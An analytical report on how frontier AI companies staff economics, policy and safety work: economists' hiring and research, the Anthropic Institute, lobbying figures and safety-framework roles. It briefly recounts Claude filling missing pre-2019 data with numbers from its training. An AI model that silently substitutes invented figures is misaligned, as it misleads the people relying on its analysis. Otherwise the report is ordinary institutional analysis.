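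Anthropic moved towards business jobs, but much less than its advertisements alone suggest. The records don't show how much of the technical hiring was for research, because technical jobs also include maintaining products, and any software firm has many engineers who do that.

AI may be limiting the number of technical openings. In an April 2026 survey at Anthropic, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers reported hiring less because of AI. Wilmers and colleagues attributed the fall in the technical share partly to the normal growth of business departments and partly to coding tools that let non-technical employees build their own software. For example, Anthropic may not advertise for an engineer if its finance team can write the program it needs.

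## Economists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Frontier AI companies employ so few economists that the role does not stand out in counts of job openings. But the companies announced most of their senior economists by name and explained why they hired them, so the role's history is unusually easy to follow.

Before OpenAI had a chief economist, its economists worked in AGI Readiness, a team that considered how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people can. On 22 October 2024, OpenAI named its first chief economist, Chatterji, a Duke University professor who had coordinated the US government's $52 billion semiconductor programme (OpenAI, 2024). Two days later, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was closing AGI Readiness and putting him in charge of its economic research.

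Anthropic started with outside advisers. On 28 April 2025, it announced a council of eight economists, including Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, to guide its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude at work (Anthropic, 2025). It added two more economists on 9 May. Peter McCrory, an applied macroeconomist who now leads the company's economics team, joined at about the same time. On 17 June 2026, he said he had joined "just a year ago", according to *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, The Transcript Desk's edited transcript of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast.

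Google DeepMind advertised for a *Senior AI Economist* in London to lead work on "post-AGI economics", including what would still be scarce and who would hold power and resources. A surviving copy of the advertisement gives a deadline of Monday 16 September, with no year. That date was a Monday in 2024 and a Tuesday in 2025, so DeepMind may have begun its search before OpenAI appointed Chatterji, though the weekday may be a mistake. The first firm date is November 2025, when the company was advertising the post, according to Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026).

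By January 2026, Google DeepMind was advertising for a "Chief AGI Economist". Another version of the advertisement, for a "Director AGI Economics", has almost the same text but adds building and managing a team. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago took the director's post. *Google DeepMind Hires AGI Economics Director* (Blockchain.News, 2026) dates his appointment to 8 May, about six months after the November advertisement.

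Anthropic hired Korinek and Chad Jones, a Stanford economist. In *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, published in July, Tiku (2026) wrote that Google and Anthropic had hired all three professors "since May". But Anthropic had already named Korinek among the first recruits to the Anthropic Institute, in an announcement that eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society* dates to 11 March. The March date is the better guide to when Anthropic decided to hire him. Both dates could be right if he started work in May. He may have finished teaching a new course before joining, since UVA Darden (2025) said in June 2025 that he would teach one in the coming academic year.

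Anthropic also recruited Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI. Two other economic researchers left OpenAI, Tom Cunningham in September 2025 and Pamela Mishkin, who had led the team for a time, in May 2026.

### What the economists do

Anthropic's economists base much of their work on records of what people ask Claude to do. McCrory's team estimates how long each task would have taken without AI, using techniques that protect users' privacy. For example, Claude might take minutes to compile a research brief that would take a person several days, but it can save little time on diagnostic images, which skilled staff already read quickly.

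McCrory's team then used Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics, to estimate the effect on the whole economy. Under the theorem, the gain from doing one task more efficiently is roughly the saving on that task multiplied by the task's share of the economy. For example, if a task accounts for 2% of all labour costs and AI halves the time it takes, the saving is about 1% of all labour costs. Adding up such savings, the team estimated that AI could raise annual labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points for a decade, roughly doubling its recent rate. After ten years, output per worker would be nearly a fifth higher than without AI.

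This estimate depends on the assumption that today's models and uses take ten years to spread through the economy. It is also a calculation of possible gains, not a measurement of past ones. McCrory acknowledged on the podcast that total factor productivity, which compares output with both labour and capital, was evidence against such gains.

Anthropic's economists also use surveys and interviews to learn what the chat records don't show. Another Anthropic team asked 81,000 people around the world about their hopes and fears for AI, and McCrory's economists found in the answers that young workers brought up job loss at twice the rate of senior ones. The economists also interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but less hiring, according to Anthropic's *Economic Research*.

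The economists build scenarios for the longer term. In September 2026, Anthropic published a model of growth, jobs and wages up to 2030, which readers can adjust to compare their own expectations with those of more than 10,000 Americans. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) contrasted these scenarios with an essay in which Imas and another economist, Ben Moll, rejected forecasts of double-digit economic growth within the next decade. They pointed out that becoming ten times richer in 15 years means growing by 16.6% a year, and that 15 more years at that rate would make the world 100 times richer. Moll listed five things that would all have to go right before such growth could happen.

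Some economists also advise governments or try to influence them. According to Anthropic, Jones joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI as an independent expert in July 2026. Korinek helped organise "We Must Act Now", a statement warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘We are driving in the fog’* that more than 200 economists had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic.

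In August 2026, OpenAI was advertising on its careers page for an economist. It wanted someone with a doctorate in economics or a related field, three to five years' experience, and a strong background in econometrics, the use of statistics in economics. Applicants also had to be able to retrieve data with SQL, a database language, and analyse it in a language such as Python or R. The economist would try to separate AI's effects from other changes in the economy, then write academic papers and policy briefings about them. OpenAI offered $266,000 to $385,000 plus shares, which is 10% to 13% less than it advertised for its researcher on loss of control.

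The other two companies have looked for economists to study possible futures for which there is little or no data. DeepMind wanted an economist who could simulate whole economies, and considered programming skill an advantage but not a requirement. Anthropic's *Transformative AI Research Economist, Economic Research* role involves building tools to forecast economic paths that have no historical precedent.

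Anthropic used to have applicants for economics jobs download data and run regressions during the assessment. Claude can now do much of that, so the company tests whether applicants can direct the model and notice its mistakes. McCrory once found that Claude, unable to get data from before 2019, had filled the gap with numbers from its training.

### Steering AI towards helping workers

McCrory also wants to use economics to influence what Anthropic builds. In September 2026 he told a Harvard audience that his team was testing whether the company could apply "directed technical change", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). The idea is that a company can choose to develop technology that makes workers more productive rather than technology that replaces them. He said of the attempt, "I don't actually know if it's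 possible or not".

The first difficulty is deciding which uses of AI count as helping. Jason Furman, the Harvard economist who chaired the event, asked about a model that replaced his research assistant. McCrory said it would help Furman and displace the assistant. A company that counted only the effect on its users would record this as a success, because the assistant isn't a user.

The economists' influence on the models also seems limited so far. In March, Anthropic assigned Hitzig to connect its economics work to model training. In June, Jack Clark, who heads the Institute, said on Odd Lots that the economic data did not feed directly into the models, although it gave the company clues about where Claude was weak or heavily used. He hoped the company would eventually use estimates of productivity gains to decide which scientific fields get early access to powerful models.

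### What chat records can and can't reveal about job loss

Chat records are good evidence of which tasks people give to AI and how that changes, but much weaker evidence of whether anyone will lose a job. Mishkin, who had pushed OpenAI to share its data on ChatGPT use, had to explain this to policymakers at a summit in India in February 2026. She told Tiku that an outsourced worker's chats don't reveal whether an AI agent is about to replace that worker, but "watching a company redesign its entire workflow to eliminate that worker will."

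The worker in Mishkin's example might use ChatGPT every day to write better emails while a manager at the client company prepares to have agents handle the whole service. The worker's chats would look like AI helping someone do their job. The client may also be using another company's model, and then OpenAI would have no record of the agents.

Economists can compare chat records with official statistics, as McCrory did in July 2026. He found that unemployment had risen no more among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people automate with Claude than among other workers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, contrasted this with chief executive Dario Amodei's May 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The US rate was 4.2%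 in June 2026. McCrory's result counts against the early end of that forecast, but the forecast period runs until 2030.

Unemployment figures can also miss the people most at risk. US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one doesn't count towards unemployment in any occupation. Payroll data can help. Lichtenberg described a dashboard by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the payroll company ADP, in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI was shrinking by more than 4% a year. Still, AI may not be the cause. McCrory's team had found in March that young workers in exposed jobs were somewhat less likely to find work, but he agreed with the podcast's hosts that the hiring boom of 2021 might explain this. He also mentioned a paper attributing it to remote work.

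| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chat records | Tasks that people give to a model | The employer's plans; use of other companies' models |
| Unemployment by occupation | Whether experienced workers are losing jobs | People who never got a first job |
| Payroll data | Changes in employment by age and occupation | Why employers hired fewer people |
| Interviews at companies | How managers reorganise work, and why | Whether other companies do the same |

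Of these, Anthropic's interviews at 58 companies come closest to what Mishkin recommended, though the sample is small and includes only companies that use Claude.

Researchers also disagree about which jobs are exposed to AI. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure, including one based on Claude conversations and one based on experts' judgments of what AI could do. The measures differed most for the jobs that people most often call at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. Measures of what AI could do gave higher estimates of exposure than measures of what people use it for.

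McCrory also noted that there is no occupation in which Claude performs every task. An employer can still cut jobs without automating any of them completely. If AI takes over 30% of the work of ten analysts, and there is no extra work for them to do, the company needs only seven.

### Why the companies say they hire economists

OpenAI's 2024 announcement was mostly about growth, jobs and spreading AI's benefits. OpenAI said Chatterji would study the effects of building AI infrastructure and help workers use AI, and that his work would help the company serve developers and businesses. The announcement did not mention any expected improvement in the models.

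Anthropic and Google DeepMind have put much more weight on AI capability. When Anthropic formed its council, it said that understanding AI's effects on jobs was becoming more important as AI advanced. In a March 2026 announcement, it predicted "far more dramatic progress" within two years and asked how powerful systems would reshape the economy. In its research agenda that May, Anthropic (2026) argued that economic research, like safety research, needs close contact with the most advanced models. In its job advertisements, DeepMind started from the assumption that AGI would arrive.

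These reasons concern what the companies expect models to do, not effects that have already appeared. In July 2026, after the companies had hired all three professors, McCrory still saw no significant effect on the American labour market. If the companies had waited for clear job losses, they would probably have no economics teams yet.

Politics could also explain the timing. Tiku connected the hiring to public anxiety and a backlash against AI companies. In July, the Pew Research Center reported that 49% of Americans were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. That month, Anthropic launched an advertising campaign about such worries. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation on AI and work, told Tiku that legislators were reluctant to act without more data, so a company that supplies the data may influence what they do. Explaining their companies' research, Google spokesperson Michael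 Appel said decision-makers needed more data to respond to what was happening, and OpenAI's Chatterji wrote that publishing quickly helped them act in time.

The type of economist each company wanted helps distinguish between these explanations. DeepMind's role is the strongest example of hiring for expected capability, because research on scarcity after AGI is of little use to a company facing questions from Congress this year. OpenAI's roles fit policy and business needs better, since Chatterji had held several economic posts in government and the later advertisement was for someone whose findings could help with both policy and products. Anthropic has hired for both kinds of work.

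Clark told Odd Lots on 17 June 2026 that he was "hiring more interdisciplinary people earlier than I would have before", though he was talking about legal scholars, not economists. For a new team on AI and the rule of law, he had planned to hire engineers first and legal experts afterwards, but he went straight to the legal experts because they could use Claude for much of the engineering.

Clark's account is direct evidence that a model's abilities changed a staffing plan, but he didn't give the original dates, so it doesn't show how much sooner the scholars arrived. Claude removed the need for the engineers who would have come first, whereas the usual explanation for how capability affects staffing is that better models create problems that specialists have to study.

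### The dispute over independence

Chatterji, Korinek, Jones and Imas are all on leave from their universities. This may protect their independence, because someone with a professorship to return to can more easily quit if the company blocks a paper. It also lets the company benefit from the university's reputation. In an interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced Imas with both his Google DeepMind and Chicago titles. But in an article on "We Must Act Now", Lichtenberg called Korinek a University of Virginia professor and did not mention his post at Anthropic, which had announced his hiring four months earlier.

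Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, thinks the companies' hiring affects academics who never join them. He told Tiku that most people on the floor of his former office at MIT had some idea of one day working for Anthropic, and that this possibility can narrow what researchers study and recommend. Korinek went from Anthropic's council to its staff in under a year, so such a move is realistic for an academic who works on AI, though this isn't evidence that he changed his views to get there. Casper has promised never to work for a big technology company, but he would accept AI companies' money through a third party because federal science funding is uncertain.

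Brad Carson, a former university president, objects to AI companies restricting what the academics they hire can publish. He compared the companies to Exxon, which would not let an employee write freely about climate change. He also said that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish. Carson would not name the employers, so outsiders can't check his claim or tell whether the papers were about economics. He chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI companies, so he is unlikely to invent a complaint against the whole industry, though he might be more willing to criticise some companies than others.

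The best-documented complaint comes from OpenAI. Tom Cunningham left its economic research team in September 2025, frustrated by limits on what it could publish, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. In a farewell message, he reportedly described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek took the message from Wired, which relied on unnamed sources. Cunningham later joined METR, an AI evaluation organisation, and his profile there, *Tom Cunningham*, confirms that he was an economist on the OpenAI team but does not explain why he left. eWeek also attributed a second departure to the dispute, but Wired's sources said only that another member of the team had left.

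Mishkin made a different criticism, that AI companies sometimes focus on a future in which AI automates every worker and give too little attention to worse working conditions or to employers using AI as a reason to restructure. A company could have this problem even if it published every paper its economists wrote, because the problem arises when the economists choose their questions.

Clark answers such criticism by pointing out that Anthropic publishes bad news too. The company has reported weaker job-finding among young workers, less hiring at companies that use Claude and a steep fall in its own recruitment of junior technical staff. Its *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) cited scenarios in which economic output doubles but wages collapse. In September, McCrory said he expected AI to widen inequality, because the people adopting it are mostly better paid. The comparison with Exxon therefore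 doesn't fit Anthropic if it means that employees can't publish anything negative about the product.

But findings like these may not hurt Anthropic much. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, regularly warns that AI will eliminate jobs, and evidence of less hiring supports him and also suggests that Claude is good enough to replace some workers. McCrory's July essay is better evidence of independence because it publicly contradicted Amodei. Even so, a finding that AI has not raised unemployment is welcome news for a company that sells AI. A harder test would be a study showing that customers gained little from Claude, or that Anthropic's product decisions had put people out of work.

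There is less evidence on the other two companies. In July, Google published a report that AI was helping workers rather than replacing them, a finding any company would be happy to release. Imas's doubts about explosive growth are stronger evidence, since he works for a company that hopes to build AGI. In *July 2026*, Levine (2026) praised the "independent atmosphere" of his DeepMind research team, where he studies AI's effects on poorer countries, but he had been there for only three weeks. At OpenAI, Chatterji signed a public statement warning of large-scale job displacement, but it did not present results from OpenAI's own data, which were the subject of Cunningham's complaint.

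Outsiders can't settle Carson's allegation from published work. Suppose a team completes ten studies, four of them unfavourable to the company, and the company blocks two of the four. Outsiders see eight studies, two of them unfavourable, and can't tell that the true share was 40% rather than 25%. They also can't repeat the research, because only the company has the full chat records.

Clark told Odd Lots that the public should have a say in what AI companies disclose, and that the law should eventually require disclosure. He was talking mainly about the companies' tests of their models. To answer Carson, a law would also have to make the companies list the studies they decided not to publish.

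## The Anthropic Institute and the growth of policy staff

On 11 March 2026, Anthropic moved its economists, its Frontier Red Team and its Societal Impacts team into a new research unit, the Anthropic Institute. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what the models can do, and the Societal Impacts team studies how people use AI. The Institute started with about 30 people, according to Field's article in The Verge, *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*.

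Clark had run public policy for more than five years before he left that job to lead the Institute as head of public benefit. Sarah Heck took over the policy team. She had been Anthropic's head of external affairs and had earlier worked at the payments company Stripe and at the White House National Security Council. Anthropic gave her team the subjects on which the company already has a position, such as model transparency, energy and export controls, and gave the Institute the open questions, including who should be told if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

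Most of the 30 already worked at Anthropic, on the three existing teams, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. The company named only three founding hires: the economic researchers Anton Korinek and Zoë Hitzig, and Matt Botvinick, a former research director at Google DeepMind, who would lead work on AI and the rule of law. The launch made safety staff harder for outsiders to count, because a team that tests models for dangerous abilities now shares a department with economists.

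### Clark's forecast and his hiring plan

Clark told Field that he had been thinking about a role like this since November 2025, and that he changed jobs largely because of the "pace of AI progress". He expected powerful AI, roughly Anthropic's term for AGI, by the end of 2026 or early 2027. He thought that in 2025 he had concentrated on policy matters such as SB 53, a California AI transparency law, at the expense of AI research and development. He expected the Institute's staff to double every year for the foreseeable future.

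No other staffing decision at a frontier AI company has such a clear link to a capability forecast. Clark gave a date for the forecast, named the month he began considering the move, cited a growth rate, and said progress in AI was the main reason. But this account comes from one person at the time of a launch, and outsiders can't check what he was thinking in November.

The hiring plan was also slow for someone who held that forecast. If powerful AI arrived in early 2027, the Institute would have had time to double at most once, leaving about 60 people to study the largest change the company had ever predicted. Clark may have thought that suitable people were scarce, or that AI would do much of the work, as he later said of the engineering for his legal team. The Institute could also use more computing power. Anthropic reserves some for pre-training, the long first stage of building a model,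 and divides the rest week by week according to "what seems most important". The Institute has no guaranteed share, but a larger allocation in a given month could let it do far more work without hiring anyone.

Doubling every year was slower than Anthropic's overall growth. The company's staff had been doubling every 8.4 months, which multiplies it by about 2.69 in a year. A unit that only doubles in that time ends the year with about 74% of its former share of the staff.

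Steady growth between the two headcounts in the prospectus would put Anthropic at about 3,100 people when the Institute opened. If both kept to their rates, the next two years would look like this:

| Date | Institute | Anthropic | Institute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 30 | 3,100 | 1.0% |
| March 2027 | 60 | 8,300 | 0.7% |
| March 2028 | 120 | 22,000 | 0.5% |

The Institute would need about 81 people by March 2027 to keep its share of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic probably won't have 22,000 employees a year after that, and judging by its pay bill for the summer of 2026, hiring may already have slowed. If the company only doubled in a year, the Institute's share would hold steady. Even so, the Institute, the best-documented case of hiring for expected capability, made up about 1% of Anthropic's staff, and Clark planned for it to grow more slowly than the rest of the company.

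### The Institute after the launch

Anthropic does not appear to have published a later staff count, so it isn't clear whether the Institute is on course to reach 60 people. Doubling at an even pace would have brought it to about 44 by the end of September.

Recruitment continued. Chad Jones joined on 30 June, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). Anthropic was still preparing the legal team in March but was hiring for it by June. It had also been working on a team to forecast AI progress. In its research agenda, published in May, Anthropic listed forecasting questions but did not name anyone to lead such a team. It also offered outsiders a four-month funded fellowship to work on the agenda with the Institute's staff, which could make the Institute's output grow faster than its headcount.

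Parts of that agenda are about events that haven't happened. One question is how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, that would properly test the decisions of company leaders, boards and governments. Another is whether a crisis involving AI would need something like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Anthropic expects the Institute's findings to become important to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

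Clark was apparently still in charge in September, when Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026) captioned a photograph of him with the title he took in March, in *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*. On 17 October he told an audience at the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in Bangkok that "the singularity has arrived", as 虎嗅网's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中AI* (2026) reported in Chinese. He described a future in which one human scientist directs hundreds or thousands of AI scientists, and a world with about ten million researchers gains a billion virtual ones. By his own reckoning, AI is advancing at least as fast as he expected in March. If his forecast determines the Institute's size, he now has a reason to hire faster than he planned, but there is no public sign that he has.

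Anthropic changed the leadership of its policy work again within five months. On 4 August it named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, as its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and government relationships worldwide. Anthropic said he had left the Long-Term Benefit Trust to take the job. He reports to the company's president, Daniela Amodei (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy as Trump tensions persist*). Heck had reported to Amodei since March, so Cuéllar probably now ranks above Heck, although Anthropic didn't describe her new position.

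### Other explanations for the Institute

Anthropic launched the Institute a few days after suing the US government. The Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar its clients from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic alleged that the government was illegally punishing it for refusing to allow mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The conflict was only weeks old in March, so it can't have given Clark the idea in November. He told Field that it hadn't "directly changed" the research agenda, but had reinforced the company's decision to release more information to the public. It could still have affected the launch date.

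An earlier dispute fits the dates better. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, publicly criticised an essay in which Clark had warned about unpredictable AI systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term as new board member*. A month later Clark was thinking about a different job. Anthropic may have wanted someone less controversial to deal with the White House, but there is no direct evidence of this, and its choice of Heck is weak evidence for it too. In mid-2025 Anthropic nearly hired a Republican for its top government-relations job, then called it off and promoted her instead, according to Varnham O'Regan in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*.

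State law may have been a smaller factor. Clark spent much of 2025 on SB 53, and he was freer to do something else once California passed it. That could explain why he was available, but not why he chose to run a research institute.

The share sale is a more plausible influence. By March there were reports that Anthropic would go public that year, and a research unit with well-known professors might reassure investors and regulators. But in the autumn Mowshowitz read the prospectus as an attempt to make Anthropic sound like a normal company, and having a department that studies intelligence explosions would work against that.

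Clark offered a commercial reason. Field asked whether Anthropic worried about spending more on long-term research while it was likely to lose income in its dispute with the government. Clark said he had "no concerns", because "people tend to buy trust", and the company had always seen its safety work as "not a cost center but a profit center". If so, Anthropic could have created the Institute to win customers, even if nobody there believed powerful AI was a year away.

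Going ahead despite the possible losses was not much of a sacrifice, because Anthropic's sales were rising so quickly that it could easily afford 30 researchers. The company told the court that at least hundreds of millions of dollars of its 2026 revenue was at risk, and several billion in the worst case.

The research agenda is more useful for telling the two motives apart. A bank deciding whether to buy Claude would want to know that the Frontier Red Team has tested it for security problems, and perhaps what the economists have learned about productivity, but it has little reason to care who could slow down an intelligence explosion. The commercial motive explains much of the older teams' work well, but it is a poor explanation for some of the new questions, which make most sense if Anthropic's leaders believe their forecast.

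### Policy staff and Washington offices

Anthropic also gave its models' growing capability as the reason for expanding its policy staff. In September 2025, when Clark still ran policy, he told Axios that the company would double its Washington staff and open an office there in 2026, having outgrown its coworking space. The new employees would work on product and on trust and safety as well as policy. According to Axios' *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz* (2025), he wanted to prepare lawmakers for how AI would change American industries within a year, and expected AI to be a major issue in the 2026 midterm elections. He called $5 billion in annual recurring revenue "small potatoes compared to where it'll be in a year", and by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's sales were running at more than 13 times that rate. He spoke of more capable models and higher sales as if they were one trend, so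 his remarks don't show which of them drove the expansion.

By March 2026, Anthropic was describing its policy team's growth as a tripling. Field reported, citing Anthropic, that the team tripled in 2025. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* (2026) reported, citing company plans, that Anthropic "is tripling" the team. If these were separate increases, the team would be on its way to nine times its size at the start of 2025. More likely, both journalists were given the same fact and reported it in different tenses. Neither gave the number of staff.

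If Anthropic's total staff grew steadily, it increased about 2.7-fold in 2025. Tripling the policy team that year would therefore have raised its share of the total by only about a ninth.

Federal lobbying disclosures offer a way to compare companies. They cover money, some of which goes to outside firms, so they are a rough guide to staffing, and they leave out work in the states and abroad. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026), Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) together give most of the quarterly totals:

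| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $0.36 million | $0.56 million | not given |
| Third, 2025 | $1.0 million | $0.92 million | $3.6 million |
| First, 2026 | $1.6 million | $1.0 million | $2.9 million |
| Second, 2026 | nearly $2 million | $1.2 million | $3.57 million |

Anthropic's lobbying spending rose more than fivefold in five quarters, and OpenAI's roughly doubled. Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of 2026, much the same as in earlier years, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times article. Google also trains frontier models, so better models alone can't explain the increases at Anthropic and OpenAI.

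The difference is probably that Google already had the staff. The campaign group Issue One counted 111 federal lobbyists paid by Google's parent company, Alphabet, in the second quarter of 2026. Google could move some of them onto AI when it needed to, and its filings for late 2025 already included at least a dozen bills on AI and children's online safety. It had also just hired a new top lobbyist. Anthropic and OpenAI had to start almost from nothing. Anthropic's lobbying spending in the first half of 2026 was nearly triple that of a year earlier, close to the company's staff growth over a year.

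Lobbying on AI also grew among organisations that train no models. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, spent $420,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year before. The consumer group Public Citizen counted more than 3,500 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, according to TechCentral.ie. That was a quarter of all federal lobbyists and 170% more than three years earlier.

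*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an October analysis by the news division of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, put the combined third-quarter lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 23% from the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the three companies add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may be counting fees that outside lobbying firms report separately, so its growth rate is safer to use than its total.

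The subjects of Anthropic's lobbying show what its policy staff were doing. In the first quarter they included military procurement, supply-chain risk and "acceptable use policy", the issues in its quarrel with the Pentagon. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that temporarily stopped Anthropic from selling its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreigners. Anthropic had to negotiate, and its lobbyists met officials from the department, the Treasury and the White House that quarter.

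The government and capability explanations are hard to separate in the dispute over export controls. The administration acted out of concern for national security, and it restricted only Anthropic's strongest models. More capable models led to a government order, which created work for lobbyists. The Pentagon dispute has less to do with any particular advance, because it was about what Anthropic would allow the military to do with Claude.

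Anthropic told Axios (2026) that it had doubled its donation to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safeguards, because of increasingly powerful models, including Mythos, and the risks they pose. The donation came a few months before the midterms, when any company with an interest in AI law had a reason to give.

Party politics has affected who gets the jobs. Anthropic annoyed some Trump administration officials by hiring several former Biden staffers in 2025. Its in-house lobbyists now include Rachel Appleton, who worked in Biden's Justice Department, and Mary Croghan, a former senior Republican aide in Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Cuéllar worked in Barack Obama's White House, but Anthropic presented him as someone who could find common ground with Republicans.

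OpenAI also has an office in Washington's Penn Quarter, with a workshop where lawmakers and officials can try its products. Hoodline (2026) reported that the company was advertising Washington jobs on both its Global Affairs team and its government sales team. An official who comes for a demonstration may be a future customer as well as a regulator, so the office serves both sales and policy.

In September 2026, OpenAI hired three people for state policy. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) linked the hires to a wave of state bills and to a strategy that Chris Lehane, the company's chief lobbyist, calls "reverse federalism". Under this strategy, OpenAI encourages large states to adopt similar rules that amount to a national standard, because Congress has struggled to pass technology laws. Jessica Schumer, who came from Amazon, covers the Northeast, and Caulder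 Harvill-Childs, a Republican who came from Meta, covers the Southeast. OpenAI would have needed regional staff like these for almost any product that many states wanted to regulate. The third hire, Thomas MacLellan, handles state policy on cyber defence, a post that OpenAI would have had little reason to create if its models were bad at hacking.

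## Safety rules that require named posts and staff

A company can commit to filling a post before its models make it necessary. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that made further work on its models depend on tests and safeguards. The company promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to GovAI's independent analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A year later, its models still hadn't reached the abilities that would require stronger protections.

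Anthropic filled the post from its existing staff. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer, was taking over from Sam McCandlish, co-founder and chief technology officer. But the policy also led to some hiring. That month the company was recruiting for several risk-management jobs, including a head of responsible scaling, according to Silicon Republic's *Anthropic updates policy to address AI risks* (2024).

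A framework of this kind requires someone to test each new model for dangerous abilities, even if the model turns out to have none. The company needs people to build and run stronger safeguards only as a model approaches a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework requires those safeguards.

### Who assesses a model and who decides

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the company's own experts assess the dangers of its models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Other employees criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead, and they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models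 already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must approve the report.

The officer also oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources" to the policy. Anthropic sets no budget or team size, so the officer, who also approves releases, largely judges what is sufficient. The policy does require that at least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report, but they needn't work on safety. Until July, all staff with ordinary clearance were entitled to the complete report. Anthropic said it changed the rule because some of the material was too sensitive to share so widely, "especially in light of the company's ongoing growth".

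Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff develop tests for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Its members are leaders from different parts of the company, and they can all have other jobs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

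OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. For self-improvement, a model reaches High when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. By that point, the company expects to have made significant progress on the "large-scale safety research, operations, and security investments" it will need at Critical. This is the closest the framework comes to a hiring trigger, because OpenAI would be investing in safety before its models reach the threshold that requires it. OpenAI doesn't state how much of the investment should go to staff.

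Google DeepMind cannot release a model widely until an internal governance body approves a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. The company runs early-warning tests for "critical capability levels". In April 2026, version 3.1 of the framework added a set of "tracked" levels and a section on governance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, called the governance section thin, with much still depending on the company's internal judgment. Requiring approval from a governance body is also looser than requiring it from a named officer, since Google could assign the task to an existing committee.

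### What European and Californian law requires

The companies wrote these frameworks before legislators required them, and GovAI describes them as a foundation for the later laws. So Anthropic didn't first appoint its officer to comply with these laws, though the laws can make such arrangements harder to abandon.

The European Union published its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. The Act's duties on new models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign in 2025 but must still comply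 with the Act.

The code goes further on staffing than the companies' own frameworks. It divides responsibility for severe risks into four parts, and a company can satisfy this commitment by assigning them as follows:

- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages the risks.
- Executives who run research or products manage the risks from their own work.
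- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also run research or products.
- Someone such as a head of internal audit checks that the system works.

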